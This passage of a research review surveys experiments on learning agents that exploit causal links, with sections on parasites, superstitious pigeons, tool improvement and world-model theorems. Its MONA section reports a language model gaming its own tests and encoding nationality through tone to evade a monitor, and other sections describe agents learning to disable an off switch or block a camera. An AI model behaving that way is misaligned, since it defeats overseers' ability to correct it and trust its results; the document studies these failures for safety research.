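The result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial first memory of defecting and losing ½, and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of initialisation, it always learned to defect, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs kept cooperating. But the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, so the agent wasn't just slow to learn to defect. The experiment shows that limiting credit to the immediate reward doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is poor evidence that such failures are common.

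### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses ½ in reward, but the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit. Because selection compares learners, giving up reward to help a rival brings no selective advantage. If there are more learners than steps between PBT rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking.

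In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training. The main exception was PBT with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network received the current user's type, chose a top article, and learned to predict which article the user would click. Showing a user an article made users of the same type more interested in similar articles and changed how often they returned, depending on how much the article interested them.

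Krueger and colleagues ran 20 matched trials with and without PBT, which ranked 20 learners by accuracy every ten steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

PBT might cause more shift because it produces better predictors, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners of equal accuracy. Learners trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more shift only above it. Krueger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This comparison is less convincing than the unit tests because a more uniform audience is easier to predict. The shift itself therefore raises accuracy, and learners with equal accuracy may differ in how much of it came from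 the shift. Some shift is also inevitable in the simulation, so it can only test whether PBT adds to it.

Context swapping made no significant difference to the amount or speed of the shift with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this environment because the copies drift apart. Once two copies have different audiences, they need different recommendations, and a learner that keeps moving between them can't adapt to either. Groups of real users would presumably drift apart too.

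### Learning to avoid interruption

Other experiments concern a human supervisor who interrupts an agent during training. The supervisor isn't part of the task, but interruptions change the rewards the agent receives. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that installing an off switch is technically easy, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off.

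Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets nothing. These interruptions reduce its average reward for going out to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, even though the designers still want it to fetch boxes.

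Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people interrupted it during training. In Orseau and Armstrong's formal version, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy but does not change the environment. The probability of interruption must stay below 1 during learning so that the agent can still try every action, but it may approach 1 over time.

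They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, does not. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in a safe state, which gives a reward of 0.9 per step and is never interrupted, or enter a cycle that gives 1 per step but where interruptions can force it to take an action with no reward. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, staying put is worth 1.8 and the cycle is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the cycle is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account stays in the safe state.

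An agent does not have to be ignorant to be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that considers every computable deterministic environment, though such a planner would be impossible to run. The proof relies on treating interruptions as changes to the agent's policy, not as part of the environment it models. A planner that learned about its off switch in some other way, and added the switch to its model, could still plan to disable it.

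### Why the update target matters

Langlois and Everitt extended this work to any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. Sarsa keeps a table of values Q(s, a), as Q-learning does. After each step, both algorithms move the value of the action just carried out towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The targets differ only in the next action, a′. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that is carried out, even if the supervisor imposed it. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whatever the supervisor does.

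Suppose a corridor leads to a goal with a reward of 1, but half the time a supervisor uses an off switch to stop the agent there permanently. The agent can first press a button that disables the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Let γ be 1.

When the supervisor makes the agent stay in the corridor, Q-learning updates the value of "stay", because that is the action carried out. The value of "go on" remains 1. Q-learning values entering the corridor by the best action available there, so entering is also worth 1. Pressing the button first is worth only 0.9, so the agent doesn't press it.

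Empirical Sarsa updates its estimates using the action actually taken next. That action is "go on", worth 1, half the time and "stay", worth 0, the other half, so entering the corridor is worth 0.5. The agent therefore learns to press the button. Evolution strategies also learn to press it, without using a table, because policies that press the button average 0.9 and the others average 0.5.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grids adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch grid, the agent had to pass a square where a supervisor would stop it permanently half the time, unless it first went to a button that disabled the switch. In the whisky grid, a bottle stood on the shortest path to the goal. Drinking it gave the agent a small reward, but afterwards random moves replaced 90% of its chosen actions, and these moves usually led away from the goal.

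| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm gets one test right and the other wrong. Methods that disregard the supervisor also disregard the whisky, because in both cases something changes the action the agent chose. Langlois and Everitt note that designers could get the right result on both tests if they treated the whisky's effect as part of the environment, by recording the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. But the designers have to know which changes they want the agent to take into account.

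The final policies behaved consistently across runs, although virtual Sarsa's behaviour in the off-switch grid fluctuated during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the fluctuation to a fixed learning rate. In a separate test of supervision, evolution strategies also found a policy that appeared cooperative when checked but exploited a flaw elsewhere.

Leike and colleagues suggested that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy but still disregards interruptions.

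Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, evolution strategies, Q-learning and two kinds of Sarsa on a choice between three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies averaged a reward of 0.55, while Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE followed neither pattern and did worst, averaging −0.54.

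The policy gradient formula assumes that the policy's own probabilities determine which actions occur, which is false in this environment. When the third action occurs and gives a reward of −1, REINFORCE makes the policy less likely to choose it, which makes the environment carry it out more often. REINFORCE may still learn to disable an off switch if the supervisor interferes only later in the episode. In that case the agent itself chooses whether to press the button, and the total reward gives that choice credit for preventing the interruption.

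### Policies too small to hold a model

Most of these policies, like the evolved circuits, were too small to hold a model. The prisoner's dilemma agents stored one or two numbers, and the grid agents stored a few for each state, so by design neither could represent the causal links.

This simplicity makes the experiments good for isolating the effect of the learning algorithm. When Q-learning and empirical Sarsa behave differently, the reason can't be that one agent has learned more about the supervisor. But it also makes it hard to predict what a large network would do, since such a network might learn about the supervisor from its inputs and then generalise to situations that training never rewarded. The news recommender was larger, with 100 hidden units, but its only input was the current user's type, and Krueger and colleagues did not look for a model inside it.

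### Shorter credit windows in language models

Language models have ample capacity to represent such effects. *MONA* compared ordinary reinforcement learning with its myopic method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two tasks with two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did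 badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopic method produced lower measured reward and better code. The model tried this strategy under both methods, but the myopic method did not reward it for writing tests that made the coding step easier.

The second task was to judge loan applications without using nationality. The model first rewrote each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

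Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The tone of the summaries conveyed nationality. With identical finances, the summary for an English applicant sounded more doubtful than the one for a Welsh applicant. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the model's performance after ordinary training but had almost no effect after myopic training.

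One experiment casts doubt on whether the model had learned to evade the monitor. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this tendency shaped the strategies it tried.

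The task doesn't establish whether the model represented the link between tone and reward. It had surely read enough to know that a doubtful summary makes rejection more likely, but it may not have used that knowledge to choose the tone. The order in which the exploit developed is compatible with gradual learning. When the researchers tested summaries on a version of the decision-maker that received no further training, they found that the early exploit needed little coordination between the summary and decision steps. A better exploit that did need coordination appeared later. Slight differences in tone could therefore have earned some reward before the decision step adapted to them. The evidence so far is all behavioural and doesn't distinguish gradual learning from deliberate planning.

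A short credit window also fails if later results enter the immediate reward by another route. In one variant, the researchers scored each summary by the result of a loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. Even the myopic method then learned to convey nationality through tone. Each step still got credit only for its own reward, but that reward now included the outcome of the next step. *MONA* therefore recommends that overseers approve actions that seem sensible in advance, without observing their results. Deploying only the most accurate of many myopically trained copies could also restore the exploit, much as PBT produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

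The researchers could vary the window more finely in a grid where the agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could first push a block in front of the camera, then get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01, so blocking the camera reduced the agent's reward at first and increased it only later.

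An agent given an approval score based on the intended behaviour did the task properly when it optimised one step at a time, but learned to block the camera when it optimised over a longer window of steps. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer window to do the task at all, but at some window lengths it still performed well without blocking the camera. The main version of this experiment used value iteration, which calculates values from a description of how the environment works. The calculation always included the effect of blocking the camera, but the agent exploited that effect only if the window was long enough.

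Lengthening the window doesn't always increase an agent's total reward. *MONA* gives a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A myopic agent may also carry out the first part of a long exploit because that part earns immediate reward, and then need only a short window to finish it. The paper therefore doesn't guarantee that myopic training prevents long exploits, but it argues that finding one by chance is much less dangerous than searching for one.

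A longer window doesn't guarantee an exploit either. In an experiment that *MONA* reports as inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have made more money by taking turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, they tried several ways to coordinate, including opening bids that encoded how much they were willing to pay, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under myopic training. The researchers suspect that long episodes and simultaneous updates to both agents made coordination hard to learn.

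## Selection without understanding in parasites, pigeons and human craft

Either planning or gradual learning could explain the behaviour of the language models in the last section. The behaviour of some living things is less ambiguous. For example, a parasitic worm that needs to reach water only once in its life can't learn how by trial and error. People can understand how their tools work, and psychologists can test separately whether they do.

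### Worms that send crickets into water

Hairworms grow inside insects on land but mate and lay eggs in water. A mature worm changes its host's behaviour so that the host enters water, where the worm crawls out. *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* (Thomas, 2002) reports two years of observations at an open-air swimming pool, where insects of nine species jumped in and released worms.

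In *Two steps to suicide in crickets harbouring hairworms* (2008), Sanchez, Ponton and colleagues tested wood crickets from southern France, leaving each one alone for 24 hours in a terrarium with a small container of water sunk into the sand. Of 173 infected crickets, 81.5% entered the water, compared with 9.82% of 158 uninfected ones.

The two groups may have differed in more than infection, because uninfected crickets live only in the forest and the researchers caught the infected ones in places such as car parks and the edges of swimming pools. Ponton, Otálora-Luna and colleagues (2011) partly addressed this problem in a later experiment, *Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation*. They placed crickets on a large ball that turned to cancel out their steps, and shone a diffuse light from one side. Every infected cricket spent some time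 walking towards the light, but 52% of the uninfected ones never did. Crickets that had released their worms 20 hours earlier came from the same places as the infected ones but were significantly less attracted to the light. Most still walked towards it at some point, so the recovery was incomplete.

How the worms do this is largely unknown. Thomas found no sign that infected crickets detect water from a distance, and suggested that they wander erratically until they come across a stream and then jump in. *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in house crickets. In a Y-shaped maze, infected crickets did not prefer the arm with water a metre away, but they were more likely than uninfected ones to enter the water once they reached it.

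Coates and colleagues also tested whether the worms make their hosts thirsty. Crickets deprived of water dipped their heads in it, whereas infected crickets climbed in completely. Infection altered the levels of 27 proteins in the crickets' blood, and dehydration altered 17 others.

Nematodes, which belong to a different phylum, have evolved a similar effect on earwigs. Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues compared gene activity in the heads of infected earwigs at different stages (*Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, 2026). Only six genes differed between early and late infection, but 233 differed between late infection and the moment the worm emerged in water. These genes are candidates for the mechanism. But the researchers collected the last group after the earwigs had entered the water, so some of the changes may be effects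 of immersion or of the worm's exit.

Selection could produce this manipulation without any worm representing a pond. As the Price equation implies, it is enough that worms inherit differences in how they affect their hosts, and that worms whose hosts reach water leave more offspring. The behaviour could also have evolved in stages. A host that wanders more is more likely to come across water, even if it doesn't yet jump in readily, and a host that jumps in readily benefits its worm even if it finds water only by luck.

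### Reasons that nobody holds

The worm's need to mate in water explains why the cricket's jump exists, but neither animal has ever considered this reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain why selection favoured a trait, although no one had to think of them for the trait to evolve.

A free-floating rationale may differ from whatever controls the behaviour. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied hairworms that infect mantids in Japan and Taiwan. Infected mantids are drawn to horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction and which water surfaces reflect. On average, light from permanent pools was 38% polarised, compared with 13% for pools that dry up. Young worms need water that lasts, and a preference for strongly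 polarised light steers infected mantids to permanent pools. In a greenhouse with four artificial pools, infected mantids entered those reflecting more polarised light more often.

Asphalt also polarises light, by about 30% on the roads that Sawada and colleagues measured. More than 80% of the mantids they collected from asphalt were infected, compared with fewer than 20% of those from trees. At one site they often found more than 100 dead worms along about 500 metres of road. In a second greenhouse experiment, infected mantids walked on a strip of asphalt more often than on three strips of cement, which polarised light less.

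The behaviour's function is to reach water, but the host follows polarised light even where this kills both host and parasite. We would expect this if selection had favoured a response to a cue without producing any representation of water. The evidence is not conclusive, because a worm inside a mantid may get no information that the road is dry. But if the worm does have a representation of water, that representation doesn't correct the error.

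Rationales are also easy to invent. Sanchez and colleagues found that worms removed from their hosts a week after the crickets were caught produced far more larvae than worms removed at once, averaging about 144,000 against 39,000 among pairs that reproduced. Infected crickets therefore leave the forest before their worms are most fertile. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that selection favoured an early start because ponds are scarce in summer and finding one may take a long time. They also acknowledge that the early wandering may just be a stage in the cricket's breakdown, with no advantage to the worm. To establish the rationale, someone would have to show that early wandering increases the worm's number of offspring, for instance by comparing regions where ponds are common and rare.

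### Pigeons fed by a clock

Some behaviour looks as though it exploits a causal link when there is none. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

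Skinner attributed the behaviour to accidental reinforcement. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does it more often and is more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner stopped the food.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a bird chooses among four acts by drawing a ticket from a box, which starts with one ticket for each act. Each time food arrives, the box gains another ticket for whatever the bird was doing. After many feedings, the most common act will account for about 52% of the bird's behaviour on average, although no act has affected the food. Chance determines which act becomes most common, so different birds should develop different rituals.

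Later experiments cast doubt on this account. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food on a timer and recorded what they did in each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds engaged in what Staddon and Simmelhag called "interim activities", such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, they settled into a "terminal response", and all four ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening.

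Accidental reinforcement does not easily explain how the pecking developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, the act that most often coincided with food. If coincidence with food were enough to strengthen an act, this one should have become the ritual. Instead, the birds abruptly dropped it and began to peck. One bird, which had never pecked before, switched between its seventh and eighth sessions.

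Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that regular feeding leads pigeons to perform food-related behaviour in anticipation of food, although they did not think this explained every case. They cited an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a key lit up shortly before food arrived. The pigeons pecked the key and kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, which reinforcement can hardly explain.

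In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) also found that the birds behaved too much alike. Their first four pigeons all paced, bobbed and bumped along the wall that held the food hopper, but none pecked it. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, pigeons circled it instead, much as they do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the rituals were probably parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, brought on by frequent food and shaped by the surroundings. Skinner was not persuaded, and in a later passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable.

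The criticisms are convincing about most of the behaviour recorded by Staddon and Simmelhag and by Timberlake and Lucas, but they do not show that accidental reinforcement never happens. Timberlake and Lucas themselves cite studies in which animals kept performing an act that had earned them food after the food stopped depending on it.

On either account, the rituals had no effect on the food. Behaviour that reliably comes before a reward is therefore poor evidence that it causes the reward. Staddon and Simmelhag also trained pigeons that had to peck a key to get food, and between feedings these birds behaved in much the same way as birds that were fed regardless of what they did. An observer who only watched the birds could not have told which of them were causing the food to arrive. The observer would have had to stop a bird from pecking and see whether the food still came, much as Layzell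 unplugged the oscilloscope to find out whether the NOT gate relied on it.

### The weighted wheel

Human tools are a harder case because their makers can reason about them. Some researchers think people developed sophisticated tools such as bows mainly by working out how they function, a view known as the cognitive niche hypothesis. According to the rival cultural niche hypothesis, people copied their predecessors and kept small improvements, often without knowing why those improvements helped.

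Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the second idea in a 2019 experiment, described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel as fast as possible.

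Two properties determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, because it then has a lower moment of inertia. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above and to the right of the axle, so that the falling weights help to turn it. The two conflict because moving weights outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

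The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the wheel speeds they produced. All earned money for the speed of their own wheels and for the performance of the next person in the chain, which gave them a reason to pass on good designs.

After the five attempts, each student took a test of causal understanding. Students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The students got no feedback on their answers.

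| | First in chain | Fifth in chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Average test score out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The faster speed is about 25 seconds per metre of track, down from 29. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement in speed, though understanding did not improve.

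Without the test, the fast wheels at the end of the chains would have looked like evidence of insight. A student who understood the physics could produce the same design as one who copied a fast wheel and made a lucky adjustment. The test distinguishes them because it includes wheels the student may never have built. Testing a network on changes outside its training serves roughly the same purpose.

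The students knew how fast each wheel had gone, so their ignorance was different from a hairworm's. They were more like the planning version of the timer program, which had learned that method B scored higher but had no information about the clock.

The test has limits too. Random guessing among three answers would average 3.3, and the students scored above that from the start, so they already understood something. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. The 95% interval for the change in test score ran from −0.34 to 0.25 points per generation, which allows for a gain of up to about one point over the four steps from first student to fifth. Some people may also have a feel for adjusting a wheel that doesn't help them judge pictures of wheels.

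In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but this made no clear difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only six one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

An incomplete theory can keep people from trying the experiments that would complete it. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels, with the weights close to the axle. They did better than students without a theory on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. This was probably because students with a theory explored less, since students without one who happened to build only balanced wheels also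 understood inertia better than the centre of mass.

### How much did partial understanding help?

Some psychologists think the wheel experiment underrates reasoning. Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of how technology accumulates focus on social skills such as teaching and imitation, and neglect what they call technical reasoning, the ability to reason about physical objects. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported their own experiment with successive generations of participants. According to a post about the study, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, understanding rose as the physical system improved.

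One clear case is enough to show that technology can improve without a gain in understanding, so this result doesn't contradict that claim. But it is evidence against treating the 2019 result as typical. It doesn't show whether better understanding led to better designs or participants learned more physics from seeing the better designs they inherited.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes another experiment, in which participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. If people merely copied, the lost information should have held back progress. The system still improved over the generations, which fits the idea that people use reasoning to reconstruct what is missing. But trial and error could fill some of the same gaps, so the improvement alone doesn't measure how much reasoning contributed.

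Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, made a related objection to the 2019 study. He argued that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students did not tinker at random, because they avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. The experimenters agree that the students had useful intuitions. Even without a theory, students mostly placed the centre of mass either at the axle or in the upper-right part of the wheel, where it helps. The experimenters think this narrowing of the search sped up the improvement.

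So partial understanding probably did guide the changes that the chains kept. It is harder to say how much it mattered, because the task was small enough for blind search to do well. Each chain built 25 wheels, and the best of 25 wheels chosen at random would on average beat about 96% of all possible arrangements. Comparing the chains with a program that moved the weights at random and kept the faster wheels could measure how much the students' intuitions contributed. A bow has many more interacting features than the wheel, so blind search would be slower and good intuitions would save more time, but a bow is also harder to understand.

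Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied causal knowledge among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania and depend on bows (ASU News, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). They interviewed skilled bowmakers about the trade-offs in making a bow and compared their answers with the results of engineering research and experiments. A commentary on the study, *Cultural evolution* (2021), concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

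In GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Boyd describes the bowmakers' understanding as partial, and Harris adds that some key aspects of Hadza bows and arrows were more likely than others to involve causal knowledge. The article presents the cognitive and cultural explanations as compatible, which seems right, because a bowmaker may understand one trade-off well enough to improve a design deliberately and follow tradition on another.

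Interviews with living bowmakers can't show what guided the original improvements. The people who first changed a feature may have understood why it helped and passed on only the design, or they may have found it by accident and later bowmakers worked out why it helped. In the wheel experiment, the researchers tested each student right after that student's own attempts, so they could compare understanding with performance at every step.

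## Theorems on when success requires a world model

The students in the wheel experiment built faster wheels without a clear gain in understanding, but every wheel rolled down the same track and the goal was always speed. If the researchers had asked for the slowest wheel instead, copying a predecessor's design would have helped much less. Several recent theorems concern agents that still succeed after changes like this. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning a causal model of the system under control. Most of the cases involving evolved circuits and parasites don't contradict this conclusion, because they don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

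### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. They then change the environment through "local interventions", each of which fixes a variable at some value or alters it by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as swapping on and off. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with known probabilities. The agent is told which intervention or mixture is in force but gets no practice in the changed environment. Its regret is the gap between its average utility and the best possible average.

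Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph of all variables that affect the utility, together with their probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, its choices determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from it. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

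The proof works by finding the mixture at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose a program scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a chip will overheat and 0 for a wrong prediction. It cannot observe the chip and knows only what engineers are doing to it. With the fan off, the chip overheats 80% of the time, so the program should predict overheating. If the engineers hold the chip at a low temperature, the program should predict that the chip won't overheat.

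Suppose the engineers now switch the fan off with probability q and otherwise hold the chip cool. The chip overheats with probability 0.8q, so the best prediction changes when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the program's prediction change at q = 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80% chance of overheating with the fan off, without measuring the chip. A similar procedure with the fan on gives a second probability. If the two differ, the fan affects the temperature. For longer causal chains, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards.

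The theorem covers "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as a problem where a variable changes the spread of a quantity but not its average, and only the average affects the best choice. Richens and Everitt also exclude problems in which one policy is best in every environment, since an agent could solve those without knowing anything about the environment.

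A more serious restriction is that the decision must not influence any part of the environment that affects the utility. Prediction tasks usually meet this condition, but the timer program does not, because its choice of method changes the speed of the clock. Every exploit involves such influence, so the theorem does not directly cover exploits. Treating the clock's response to each method as part of the scoring rule would satisfy the condition. But the proof takes the scoring rule as given, so the observer would be assuming that B slows the clock, not inferring it from the policy. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that influence the environment, because they use the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

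### Pursuing many goals in one environment

A later theorem does cover actions that change the environment. It addresses a dispute in robotics, in which Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals in a single environment. This environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its transition probabilities never change.

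A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

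√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal (δ = 0) and at most about 0.14 if δ = 0.5. The error is also at most 0.10 for an agent that maintains only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501, so modest success at very long tasks implies about as much knowledge as optimal performance on shorter ones.

In the proof, an observer finds out how often action a in state s leads to state s′ by setting a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways and treating the agent's first move as a bet on one of them. The agent can press a left-hand button and then try the action 25 times, with at most k tries leading to s′. Or it can press a right-hand button and make the same 25 tries, with more than k leading to s′. The goal has a depth of 51 because each try involves two subgoals and the button adds one.

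When k is 0, the right-hand button is the better choice unless the transition is very rare. When k is 25, pressing the left-hand button always succeeds. As the observer raises k, a good agent switches buttons near the median number of successes, which is 12 or 13 if P is 0.5. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less accurate.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. These agents planned with learned models of the environment, so the experiment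 tested only whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour, not whether training produces one in an agent built without it.

Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose method B makes the current rise and the clock slow down in the same time step. An agent given new goals needs to know that B leads to both changes, but it may not need to know whether the current affects the clock or the clock affects the current. The direction matters once engineers change the current themselves.

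### What an agent can leave out

The error bound is uninformative when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. The policy of an optimal myopic agent puts no limit on any transition probability. To slow a clock in the next step, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to slow it. It picks B whether the chances are 90% for B and 10% for A, or 2% for B and 1% for A. A short credit window therefore removes one source of pressure to learn a world model, although a network may still learn one for other reasons.

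Agents with long-term goals can also leave rare events out of their world models. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. Such an agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. An unusual simulator bug might be such a transition, so even a very capable agent may not represent some of the causal links through which its actions take effect.

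An agent with a single goal needs even less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state.

The observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original range, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas fully describing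 the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

The same count applies to a reward that depends only on the next step, if the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents. A myopic policy gives information about the environment, because it shows which action is better in each state, but these comparisons don't determine any individual probability. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model, and a table with one action for each state would hold all 46 bits.

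### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never acts at random and observes the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of winning every bet, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For an optimal agent with P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the error is at most about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

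The theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no deadline, so after pressing the right button, the agent can act at random and will eventually complete its 25 tries. Only the first move requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a program whose goals concern only the lists it sorts doesn't need to know about a clock outside.

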